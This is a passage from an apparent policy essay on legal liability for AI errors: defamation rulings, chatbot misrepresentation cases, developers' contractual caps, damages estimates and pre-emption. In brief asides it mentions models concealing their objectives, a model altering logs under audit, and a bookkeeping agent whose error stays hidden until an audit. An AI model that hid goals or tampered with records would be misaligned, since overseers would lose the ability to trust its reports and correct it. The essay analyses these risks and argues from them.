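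The publishers sought an order to stop the statements. Under the German civil code, they did not have to prove fault, but they did have to show that the statements were Google's own. Germany's highest civil court had treated ordinary search results as other people's content, which a search engine must act on only after learning of an obvious violation. The Munich court held that AI Overviews are different because Google's AI evaluates the sources, answers in its own words and, in this case, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google alone controls the algorithms, and could at least have compared the answer with its sources. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the theory of liability as unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary.

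Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that people are liable for false statements even when readers could have looked up the truth, just as a newspaper is liable for a false headline above an accurate article. It added that AI Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. But it also noted that the summary contained no hint that it might be unreliable, so a prominent warning might still help Google in another case.

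The court didn't need to decide whether Google should have to check an answer only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained. Google had told the publishers' lawyers to use an online form, and three weeks after their first letter it asked for more information. The false text later disappeared, and a new version warned users not to confuse the publishers with a dubious company. The court issued the order anyway, because Google had not made a binding promise to stop and could not rule out that the text would return.

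The order is provisional. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google planned to appeal, and no appeal court appears to have ruled by early December. Other German judges may disagree. A Berlin court ruled on AI search results within days of the Munich decision, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). Another firm, SKW Schwarz, says two recent German decisions take different approaches.

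| | US suits | Munich ruling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault | Negligence or actual malice | Not required for an order to stop |
| Warnings to users | Helped OpenAI win in Georgia, undecided in Delaware | Being able to check the sources is no defence |
| Complaint to the company | Evidence of fault | Possibly required, but the court left this open |
| What the claimant can win | Damages | An order to stop, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach |

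A claimant can win more easily in Munich than in an American court, but the company pays only legal fees for the first falsehood. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and no compensation. Damages would have required proof of fault, as they do in the United States. Such a ruling therefore mainly deters a company from repeating a falsehood, while an American verdict could make it pay millions for harm a falsehood has already done.

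### How warnings affect the incentive to be accurate

A company facing these claims can warn users, block the claimant's name, correct the specific error or train its model to make fewer errors. Warnings are the cheapest option, and they have already helped win a case. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn credit the victory over Walters partly to how "meticulously" the company warns users about hallucination. Eric Goldman's blog concludes that this whole category of lawsuit is moot if warnings are enough to defeat liability.

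A defence based on warnings could even leave a developer worse off for improving accuracy, because the defence is strongest when readers don't believe the chatbot. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's statements about people are false, and users who have learned to distrust it believe one in ten of the false ones. Then 1% of its statements are both false and believed. If the developer cuts the error rate to 2%, users may come to trust the chatbot and believe nine in ten of its false statements. The share that is both false and believed then rises to 1.8%, so the developer faces a greater risk of defamation suits even though the error rate has fallen to a fifth of its earlier level.

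Users might well be better off with the second chatbot, and a developer has commercial reasons to build it. The judge in *Walters* also gave OpenAI credit for trying to reduce hallucination, so a developer that relied on warnings alone would be taking a risk. But the judge did not set a maximum error rate.

The Munich court's reasoning avoids this problem. A company that sells a product as a source of answers cannot easily defend itself by saying that nobody should believe those answers. If American courts reasoned similarly, warnings would still help readers, but developers would have more to gain from accuracy.

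### Blocking names and correcting errors

In December 2024, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to produce certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT said he had gone to prison for bribery, when in fact he had helped to expose it. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. Starbuck's complaint against Meta alleges that the company eventually made a similar fix, removing his name from its chatbot's written answers altogether.

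Blocking a name protects its owner, but it also affects everyone who shares the name and anyone with a legitimate question about them. The model remains just as likely to make up accusations about other people.

Blocking a person's name is cheaper for the developer than training the system to make fewer false accusations. Suppose 500 people a year complain of false accusations, and each complaint carries an expected liability of $20,000, for a total of $10 million. A $3 million training programme that halves the number of false accusations would save $5 million, so it is worth buying. But if the developer can block a name for $1,000, it can deal with all 500 complaints for $500,000. The training would then save only $250,000 in blocking costs, and the developer would no longer have a legal reason to pay for it.

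Correcting the error is better for users, who can still ask about the person, but it is harder to do reliably. A newspaper can delete a false article, but a model writes a new answer each time and may repeat the falsehood in different words. The revised AI Overview in the Munich case is encouraging because it addressed the confusion between the companies. But the threat of a fine for every repetition could push Google towards blocking, since the surest way to obey the order is to show no AI Overview when someone searches for the publishers.

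### Training models to guess less

Training is the only one of these responses that stops a model making false accusations against people who have never complained. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) explains why ordinary training leaves so many errors. A model learns to produce plausible text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the authors expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

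Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most of the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers. If the model is instructed to answer only when it is more than 90% confident, a wrong answer should lose nine points. The same guess then has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 9, or −8, so the model scores higher by answering "I don't know".

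OpenAI illustrated the difference with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that is deliberately hard.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model looks slightly better if one counts only right answers, although it was wrong almost three times as often.

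Defamation law works somewhat like the scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend, since a developer can have to pay damages for a false accusation but not for "I don't know." This is the best reason to think that such suits could make models more honest about uncertainty as well as more cautious about names. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure is much more useful than one that refuses to discuss a person at all. But courts penalize developers for only a few of a model's errors, long after they happen, whereas test scores affect decisions throughout training.

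Error rates have fallen. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that, with web search on, GPT-5's answers to typical requests were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. But *German Court Holds Google Liable For False AI Overview Answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found AI Overviews regularly gave wrong information and made claims their cited sources didn't support. These findings cover all kinds of factual errors, so a model could make fewer errors overall and still attribute invented crimes to people about whom little has been written.

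It is hard to credit defamation suits with much of the improvement. OpenAI won the only such case against it to reach judgment, and by then it could already present evidence of extensive work on hallucination. Customers want accurate answers whether or not anybody sues, and a Google spokesperson quoted by DW said the company invests heavily in the quality of AI Overviews. The clearest changes after complaints were the blocked names and the corrected AI Overview, and each mainly helped the person or company that had complained.

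## Wrong answers from company chatbots, and who pays for them

In the defamation suits, the companies that trained the models also ran the services that produced the accusations. But a chatbot on an airline's or a shop's website often runs on a model that another company trained. The airline or shop is the deployer, the business that uses the model to serve customers, and a misled customer will normally sue it instead of the developer. The deployer's losses give the developer a reason to build a better model only if some of the cost reaches the developer.

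### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that someone who had already travelled could still claim the discount within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to the airline's policy, which ruled out claims made after the trip.

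Moffatt paid about C$1,600 for flights to Toronto and back and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

Air Canada told the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

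Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on that information. The link to the correct policy didn't excuse Air Canada, because the airline could not explain why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada also cited its contract terms but never produced them.

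Although this was a negligence case, Rivers found a lack of reasonable care without discussing how the airline had tested or monitored the chatbot. An airline that presented good testing records and a clear contract might have a stronger defense.

Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, or C$812.02 in total. The economist Joshua Gans thought this "way too low" for the trouble involved. Air Canada paid only C$161.14 more than if it had refunded the C$650.88 when Moffatt asked. On those sums alone, a company would save money by refusing every such refund as long as fewer than about 80% of the refused customers later won. Staff time and bad publicity make refusal less attractive, but the award itself does little to deter it. The tribunal hears claims of up to C$5,000, according to the law firm Lerners, so even a much more expensive error could not have cost the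 airline much there.

### Later cases

A German court has since rejected a similar defence. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a consumer organisation's suit against a cosmetic treatment business run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The business's website chatbot allegedly called them specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery, which they were not. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm refused to treat the chatbot as a third party and ordered an end to the false claims. It held the doctors responsible regardless of what data had gone into the chatbot, but allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. DLA Piper suggests courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their chatbots tell customers.

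Another dispute ended without a lawsuit. *Dealership revoked offer to buy back customer's BMW, blaming wayward AI chatbot* (Harris, CBC, 2026) describes how Zack Giacomelli tried to sell his car back to BMW Toronto. The dealership's chatbot mistakenly offered him C$27,162.79, the amount he still owed on the car. The dealership withdrew the offer, then reinstated it after CBC got in touch. The Drive reported that the sales manager blamed the chatbot's mistake on a human employee's miscommunication. The dealership now leaves such transactions to humans, according to Autoblog's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* (2026).

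A better model might not have prevented either Canadian error. The dealership traced its error to a person. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system it used, and Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. A deployer can often prevent such mistakes more cheaply than a developer can, by giving the chatbot the right policy or not letting it make offers.

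DLA Piper knew of no US decision of this kind as of June 2026. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* suggests that American courts could use the doctrine of apparent authority. This doctrine binds a business to an agent's promises if the business led customers to believe the agent could make them. A branded chatbot in an official customer-service role may well give that impression. Schneier (2026) argues in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company would then be as responsible for a summary written by AI as for one written by a person.

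### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has ruled out the defence that Rivers found remarkable. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts says some AI developers had tried that defence, and calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

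Under AB 316, a developer can no longer defend itself by blaming the model's autonomy, but the law doesn't give anyone a new right to sue. A defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. For example, a developer can blame an airline for supplying an outdated fare policy. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, points out that the law leaves open how to divide responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

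### What developers' contracts leave them to pay

Developers and deployers usually divide these costs in advance by contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the models come "as is" and the business customer is responsible for deciding whether the outputs suit its purpose. The customer must also tell its own users that factual claims "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". Rivers saw no reason to expect Moffatt to do that kind of double-checking. Some software companies pass the warning on to their own customers, and Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three contracts that do.

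If a deployer loses money, it can recover little from the developer. Anthropic excludes liability for lost profits and loss of goodwill, and limits other damages to "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months". The limit applies even to negligence and strict product liability. A May 2025 agreement from OpenAI has a similar cap, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. OpenAI's terms still capped damages at a year's fees in 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*. Cohere, another developer, also caps damages at a year's fees.

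Suppose a retailer pays $60,000 a year for a model, and its chatbot wrongly promises customers $200,000 in refunds. The retailer has to pay whatever its insurance doesn't cover. Even if it proved the developer was at fault, it could recover at most $60,000 under such a cap. It would more likely get nothing, because the developer never promised accurate answers.

These contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and damages. Anthropic and OpenAI both indemnify business customers against claims that the models' outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, and the usual cap on liability doesn't apply. Neither offers this protection for wrong answers. Developers are evidently willing to take on a large legal risk when it is in their interest, perhaps because customers would otherwise hesitate to buy.

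Some indemnities protect the developer instead. The 2025 agreement required OpenAI's customers to cover the company against third-party claims related to the applications they built. If a passenger sued OpenAI over an airline chatbot's false promise, the airline might have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own. Anthropic asks for less, mainly protection against claims over data that the customer supplied or use that broke Anthropic's rules. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also makes people who use its AI agents "responsible for actions they take and content they share".

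A liability cap doesn't bind the passenger, but a negligence claim against the developer would still be difficult because the loss is purely financial. Developers are therefore best protected against small commercial losses like Moffatt's, which are probably among the most common harms chatbots cause.

### How a deployer's losses can still reach the developer

A developer that pays no damages can still lose revenue if deployers will pay less for an unreliable model. Nikita Tsoy models this effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. In the paper's example, which is close to the Air Canada case, competing travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

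The provider, which is the model's developer, first decides how much safety data to train the model on. Each agency then negotiates a fee for access, decides whether to buy more safety data of its own, and chooses how much to sell. An agency's cost per unit sold is

a + b/n^β

Here n is the effective amount of safety data. The agency's own data count for more than the provider's because they fit its task better. The parameter a is the cost that would remain with unlimited data, and b is the cost of the errors that more data can reduce. The exponent β measures how quickly those errors become rarer as data are added.

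A simplified example, not from Tsoy's paper, shows how strongly liability could affect how much data a company buys. Suppose one company pays for both the errors and the data, its output is fixed, each training example costs $1, and β is 0.5. With 10,000 examples, its chatbot gives 200 costly wrong answers a year. The company buys data until another dollar's worth would save less than a dollar in errors, so the best number of examples, n, grows as b^(2/3).

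| Cost per wrong answer | Training examples bought | Wrong answers per year | Total cost of wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | 2,150 | 431 | $4,300 |
| $100 | 10,000 | 200 | $20,000 |
| $1,000 | 46,400 | 93 | $93,000 |

If the cost of each error rises from $100 to $1,000, the company buys about 4.6 times as much data and makes about 54% fewer errors. That is a large improvement, but far less than proportional to the increase in liability. If a contract leaves the company paying only $10 of the original $100, and nobody else buys data to make up the difference, the company buys about a fifth as much data and errors more than double (first row).

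In Tsoy's full model, the provider gains from safety only through its fees. The agencies would together pay for more safety training, but each negotiates separately, so the provider doesn't receive the full value of the improvement and may invest too little. But the same training improves the model for every agency, so with enough agencies, the provider may do so much safety training that they buy no safety data of their own.

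Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. New liability gives the provider more reason to invest in safety but makes its business less profitable. Safety spending rises if training can prevent most of the accidents, but it can fall if most would happen anyway, because the liability then acts more like a tax on sales. A law that only moves existing liability from the agencies to the provider doesn't change safety spending, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees.

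This last result suggests that developers' liability caps may matter less than they seem to. If deployers bear the losses but pay correspondingly less for an unreliable model, the developer still bears some of the cost. But deployers would have to know how often each model fails and negotiate a price that reflects it. Anthropic charges its published rates unless a customer has agreed to other terms, and a small shop probably has little power to negotiate. The shop can switch to another developer, but only if it can tell which model will make fewer mistakes.

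In an extension with several competing developers, safety investment stays the same and only the fees fall, provided that switching between them is costly. Open-weight models, which deployers can run themselves, generally lead to less total safety investment because each deployer has to pay for its own additional training.

Tsoy's model covers only minor errors, such as toxic remarks and unqualified advice, not catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that these errors become steadily rarer as developers and deployers add safety data. That is reasonable for a chatbot that misstates a refund policy, since a company can collect examples of the mistakes. But the bookkeeping agent described earlier adds nothing to b until an audit, so nobody in the model has a financial reason to pay for training that would correct it.

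## Whether the expected costs are large and early enough

Contracts protect developers from most of their business customers' losses, so the large costs have to come from claims by injured people, bystanders and governments. Little is known about what those claims are worth. Air Canada paid C$812.02, and OpenAI paid Mark Walters nothing. The families who sued Character Technologies and Google settled on undisclosed terms.

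The best-known large payment in an AI case was for pirating books, not for a chatbot's behaviour. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors at least $1.5 billion plus interest for downloading millions of pirated books, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* (2025). The sum could be that large because copyright law sets damages per work, without proof of loss, and a single class action covered roughly half a million works. A family suing over a death has to prove its losses, and its case doesn't combine hundreds of thousands of claims.

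The $1.5 billion settlement was a serious cost at the time. It exceeded Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2025, which was $1.2 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and insurance didn't cover all of it (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). But the company has grown so fast that by the third quarter of 2026, the same amount was about eight days' revenue.

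### What Anthropic tells investors

A US company must publish a prospectus, called an S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed its S-1 in October 2026, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The filing warns that misaligned models could act harmfully at scale without human intervention, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure alignment as models get better at concealing their objectives. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

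According to Anthropic's IPO filing, a severe incident could bring liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). But delaying or restricting a model for more safety testing could also hurt the company's competitive position. *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) points out more ordinary legal risks, including a demand for information from the Federal Trade Commission, uncapped indemnities, and copyright questions about training data that courts have not settled.

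Shareholders can sue a company that hid a risk from them, so its lawyers have good reason to list every risk they can think of. The 94 pages of warnings in Anthropic's S-1 are therefore not a forecast. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks it plays down the danger and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem.

Reserves, the money a company sets aside for expected losses, would be a better guide. But US accounting rules require a company to record a lawsuit loss only once the loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it. Few injury suits meet that test until they are close to settlement, so a company could face hundreds of them and record almost no reserves for them.

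### What deaths would cost at $10 million each

Without public figures, one can only give a range. The table values each death at the $10 million that US regulators use and assumes that the developer pays for all of them. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's revenue that quarter was $17 billion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Multiplying by four gives annualized revenues of $40 billion for OpenAI and $68 billion for Anthropic.

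| Deaths paid for per year | Damages | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of OpenAI's valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $100 million | 0.25% | 0.15% | 0.008% |
| 100 | $1 billion | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.08% |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 25% | 15% | 0.8% |

OpenAI is probably near the first row today. Bernard and Hendrix report that Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel had brought 16 suits against it by mid-October 2026. Some of those suits are over nonfatal injuries. If only one death in five leads to payment, the shares fall to a fifth of those shown. Punitive damages would raise them. Nobody knows how many deaths a fully informed court would attribute to ChatGPT, but more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so the second row is plausible.

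Expected costs of a quarter of a percent of revenue may still be enough to make a developer add safeguards. In the deterrence model, the developer compares a safeguard's cost with the liability it would avoid, so total revenue doesn't matter. At ten deaths a year, a safeguard that prevents a fifth of them saves $20 million, enough to pay for a sizeable team of engineers and clinicians. At 100 deaths, it saves $200 million. Parental controls and better responses to users in distress could easily be worth funding for savings of that size.

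Suppose a new model would raise OpenAI's revenue by 10%. Delaying its launch by a month would cost about $333 million, more than three times the entire annual bill in the first row. To justify that cost, the extra month would have to prevent at least 34 deaths for which OpenAI would otherwise pay. The likely level of liability therefore gives the company a reason to add safeguards that don't delay a launch, but rarely a reason to postpone one. This weakens the argument about misalignment, because testing for a latent disposition takes time before release.

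Neither company appears to publish its total spending on safety, which would be a useful comparison for these sums. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cite its unfulfilled pledge to give safety research a larger share of its computing power. Such a pledge might give plaintiffs a standard to hold a company to, but companies could also respond by no longer making pledges.

### From release to judgment

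The time between a harm and its legal outcome varies a great deal.

| Case | Harm | Outcome | Months between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | November 2022 | Ruling, February 2024 | 15 |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | February 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | 23 |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | April 2025 | Pending, December 2026 | 20 so far |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | April 2019 | Verdict, August 2025 | 76 |

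Models change faster than lawsuits proceed. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the Raines sued. GPT-5.2 followed in December 2025, and by December 2026 the company's newest model was GPT-6.2. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so any verdict in the Raines' case will be about a model that ChatGPT no longer offers.

Whether such a verdict could still guide design depends on what the jury objects to. A finding against the alleged instruction never to end a conversation, or against remembering intimate details to keep users talking, would apply to any chatbot designed the same way. A finding that GPT-4o was too flattering would be much less useful to engineers working on the next model, which will have been trained differently. The problem is worse for hidden dispositions, since one model's tendency to alter logs under audit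 may be a poor predictor of its successor's. A ruling on process, such as which tests a careful developer runs before any release, would stay relevant longest.

Delay also makes a payment matter less to the developer. A company that discounts future costs at 20% a year treats $10 million payable in five years as about $4 million today. Growth has an even larger effect because it makes the payment a smaller share of revenue. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year, so a $100 million judgment would have taken 7% of a quarter's revenue at the start of that period and 0.6% at the end.

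A developer might also hesitate to fix a model while a suit is pending, in case the fix looks like an admission. Federal courts deal with this by barring claimants from using later safety improvements to prove negligence or a defect. California's courts allow that evidence in strict-liability claims, on the theory that a mass producer would be foolish to keep selling a dangerous product just to avoid creating such evidence. OpenAI has repeatedly changed ChatGPT since the first suits, which fits that theory.

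### Costs that arrive before a judgment

A developer starts paying legal fees as soon as it is sued. The coordinated California cases alone may involve about 60 witnesses, and OpenAI also faces suits by nine states in nine state courts. If each of Tech Justice Law's 16 suits cost $5 million to defend (an illustrative figure), OpenAI would spend $80 million even if it won them all, which is close to the cost of ten deaths in the table. But careful developers also pay legal fees when they are sued, so these fees are poorly targeted at bad conduct.

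Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, can hurt more. Engineers and executives have to explain under oath what they knew, and plaintiffs' lawyers read their messages. In the Tesla case, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla had said it could not find. A developer that expects this scrutiny has a reason to make better decisions, but also to keep fewer written records of them.

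An approaching trial date can also push a company to settle. YouTube and its parent Google settled one of the leading social media suits a month before its scheduled trial in Los Angeles (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). Other companies learned that YouTube preferred not to risk that trial, but they did not learn how much it paid, because the terms are confidential.

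For a listed company, bad publicity from a lawsuit can reduce market value by far more than any damages award. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so a 1% fall in its share price would erase $15 billion, more than it would pay in damages for 1,000 deaths. There is little evidence yet that investors react this strongly to AI injury suits, and if they did, they would have little power over Anthropic's management. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust can elect a majority of the board.

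### Tesla and the social media companies

Lawsuits in two other industries are further along. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot software dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction in Florida at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury set compensatory damages at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of them. It added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla argued that a pre-trial agreement capped the total at $172 million, and said it would appeal. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

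The Tesla case is relevant to AI developers because the jury held the company partly responsible even though the driver admitted fault. A jury could likewise hold OpenAI partly responsible despite its defence that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. The award against Tesla was also far above $10 million per life. Tesla had badly misjudged its position and had reportedly turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. It settled other Autopilot suits within weeks of the verdict.

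But $243 million is less than a day's revenue for Tesla. The award came more than six years after the crash, and the car's software had changed many times by then. A regulator arguably had a more visible effect on how Tesla sold the product. California's motor vehicle department threatened to suspend the company's licence to sell cars there over its marketing, and Tesla dropped the name "Autopilot" from that marketing in early 2026.

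The social media suits resemble the chatbot suits more closely, since plaintiffs in both accuse companies of designing products to keep young people hooked. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury in the first test trial found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a 20-year-old woman $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share was $4.2 million, about eleven minutes of its revenue. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million for breaking its consumer protection law.

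Small awards can still add up. The Los Angeles trials are tests for thousands of similar suits, and the companies have been disputing how the next cases should be tried, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos. Fight Bid To Merge 2 Bellwether Trials In LA*. If 2,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, the total would be $12 billion. That assumption is generous because lawyers pick test cases carefully and later plaintiffs may have weaker evidence.

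In August 2026 Meta settled with state attorneys general and agreed to sweeping changes in how minors can use Instagram and Facebook (Wilkins, 2026, *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram*). This is the clearest recent example of litigation changing a product at scale. The settlement came five months after the verdicts, but more than a decade after the woman in the Los Angeles case first used the companies' apps as a small child. Meta was also facing the states, so private damages were only part of the pressure.

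The delay may be shorter for the next industry. Bernard and Hendrix think the settlement made the states more eager to bring such cases, and much of what the eight states allege against OpenAI repeats their case against Meta. OpenAI can learn from Meta's case what such claims can lead to, without first losing a trial itself.

### What economists have measured

The best-known sceptics of product liability are Polinsky and Shavell, even though Shavell's model underlies much of the case for lawsuits. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), they argue that for widely sold products, the benefits of liability may not justify its costs. Customers and regulators already push manufacturers towards safety, victims often have insurance, and every dollar that reaches a victim costs about another dollar in legal and administrative expenses. They reviewed studies of small aircraft, cars and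 a childhood vaccine, and found no clear sign that more liability had made any of them safer. Accident rates for small aircraft fell at much the same pace before and after a surge in litigation.

John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that a handful of studies of particular industries cannot support such a broad conclusion, and that regulators are often slow or short of resources. They also think victims are entitled to hold a manufacturer to account whether or not this deters anyone.

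Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies only partly to AI. ChatGPT is very widely sold, which makes it the kind of product their argument covers. But no agency approves chatbots before release the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and customers can hardly judge the risk that a model will encourage a delusion. Polinsky and Shavell accept that liability is easier to justify where regulation and market forces are weak.

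Another worry is that liability stops companies from innovating. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this in 1993 by comparing large American manufacturers' research spending with the cost of product liability in their industries. Liability at the average level was associated with 15% more research spending relative to sales, but at very high levels the relationship turned negative. The study can't show how much of the extra research went into safety, but it suggests that modest liability leads firms to redesign products more than to abandon them.

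Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied the opposite case. Around 1990, thousands of patients sued over faulty jaw implants, and the manufacturer went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of polymer for each implant. DuPont generally won, but its legal costs were far out of proportion to its sales of the polymer, and it and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by about 36% relative to the others, while the suppliers' own polymer patents did not change significantly.

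Like DuPont, the developer of a general-purpose model supplies an ingredient for other companies' products. Heavy liability might lead it to stop serving hospitals or crisis lines, which would not make the model itself safer. But a developer has more control over its model's behavior than DuPont had over the design of a jaw implant, and more to gain from improving it.

A later study by the same two economists is more encouraging. In late 2009, American newspapers reported that CT scanners had given patients excessive doses of radiation. Galasso and Luo found that manufacturers responded with more patents and new products that reduced this risk. They did so mainly because customers were afraid, not because of court awards. This supports the idea that publicity from a lawsuit can matter more than the payment, and suggests that publicity directs research towards the danger people have just read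 about.

None of these studies examines hidden defects that haven't yet hurt anyone. Even the encouraging ones show firms responding to injuries that customers or lawyers had already noticed.

### Companies that cannot pay, and companies that cannot wait

The largest developers can pay for far more harm than the $10 billion that Weil took as the rough limit of insurance. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, enough to pay damages for about 14,700 deaths at $10 million each. It could also raise money by selling shares, although perhaps not after a disaster it had caused. But it had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, so victims would have to compete with very large creditors.

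Lawsuits can be a greater threat to smaller companies. Character.AI, once valued at $1 billion, went bankrupt in October 2026 after suits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning revenue (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). US bankruptcy law normally pauses lawsuits against a company, and the victims then share what is left with other creditors. Character.AI's founders had returned to Google two years before the bankruptcy. Someone designing the next companion app may reasonably conclude that the worst outcome falls mainly on whoever still owns the company.

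Money troubles can also make a solvent company less careful. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, 20% below its hopes, after losing $13.5 billion on its operations in the previous quarter. The shortfall is about $12.5 billion a year, more than the full cost of 1,000 deaths in the table. The shortfall is also certain, whereas any damages might come some years later.

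Anthropic also faces competitive pressure. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, as much as 60 deaths would cost it. Mowshowitz interprets its prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down its most advanced work alone and wants any slowdown to apply to the whole industry. A rule that made every developer pay for the same harms would at least avoid putting careful developers at a disadvantage.

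Trout describes two further distortions. One is "charity hazard", the expectation that a government will bail the company out. The other is that a serious accident at one AI company would damage the reputations of all of them, so each bears only part of the reputational damage from its own carelessness.

### Federal pre-emption and liability shields

Almost all the suits described so far depend on state law, which Congress can override. As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a statute barring suits over AI injuries. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered unlawful. Such an order has little direct effect on an ordinary negligence claim, which rests on general rules rather than an AI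 statute.

The White House went further in March 2026, when it published a legislative framework asking Congress to stop states from penalising developers for third parties' unlawful use of their models, while keeping general laws against fraud and for the protection of children. Under such a statute, the Raines could probably continue their lawsuit, but the families of people killed by ChatGPT users might not be able to continue theirs.

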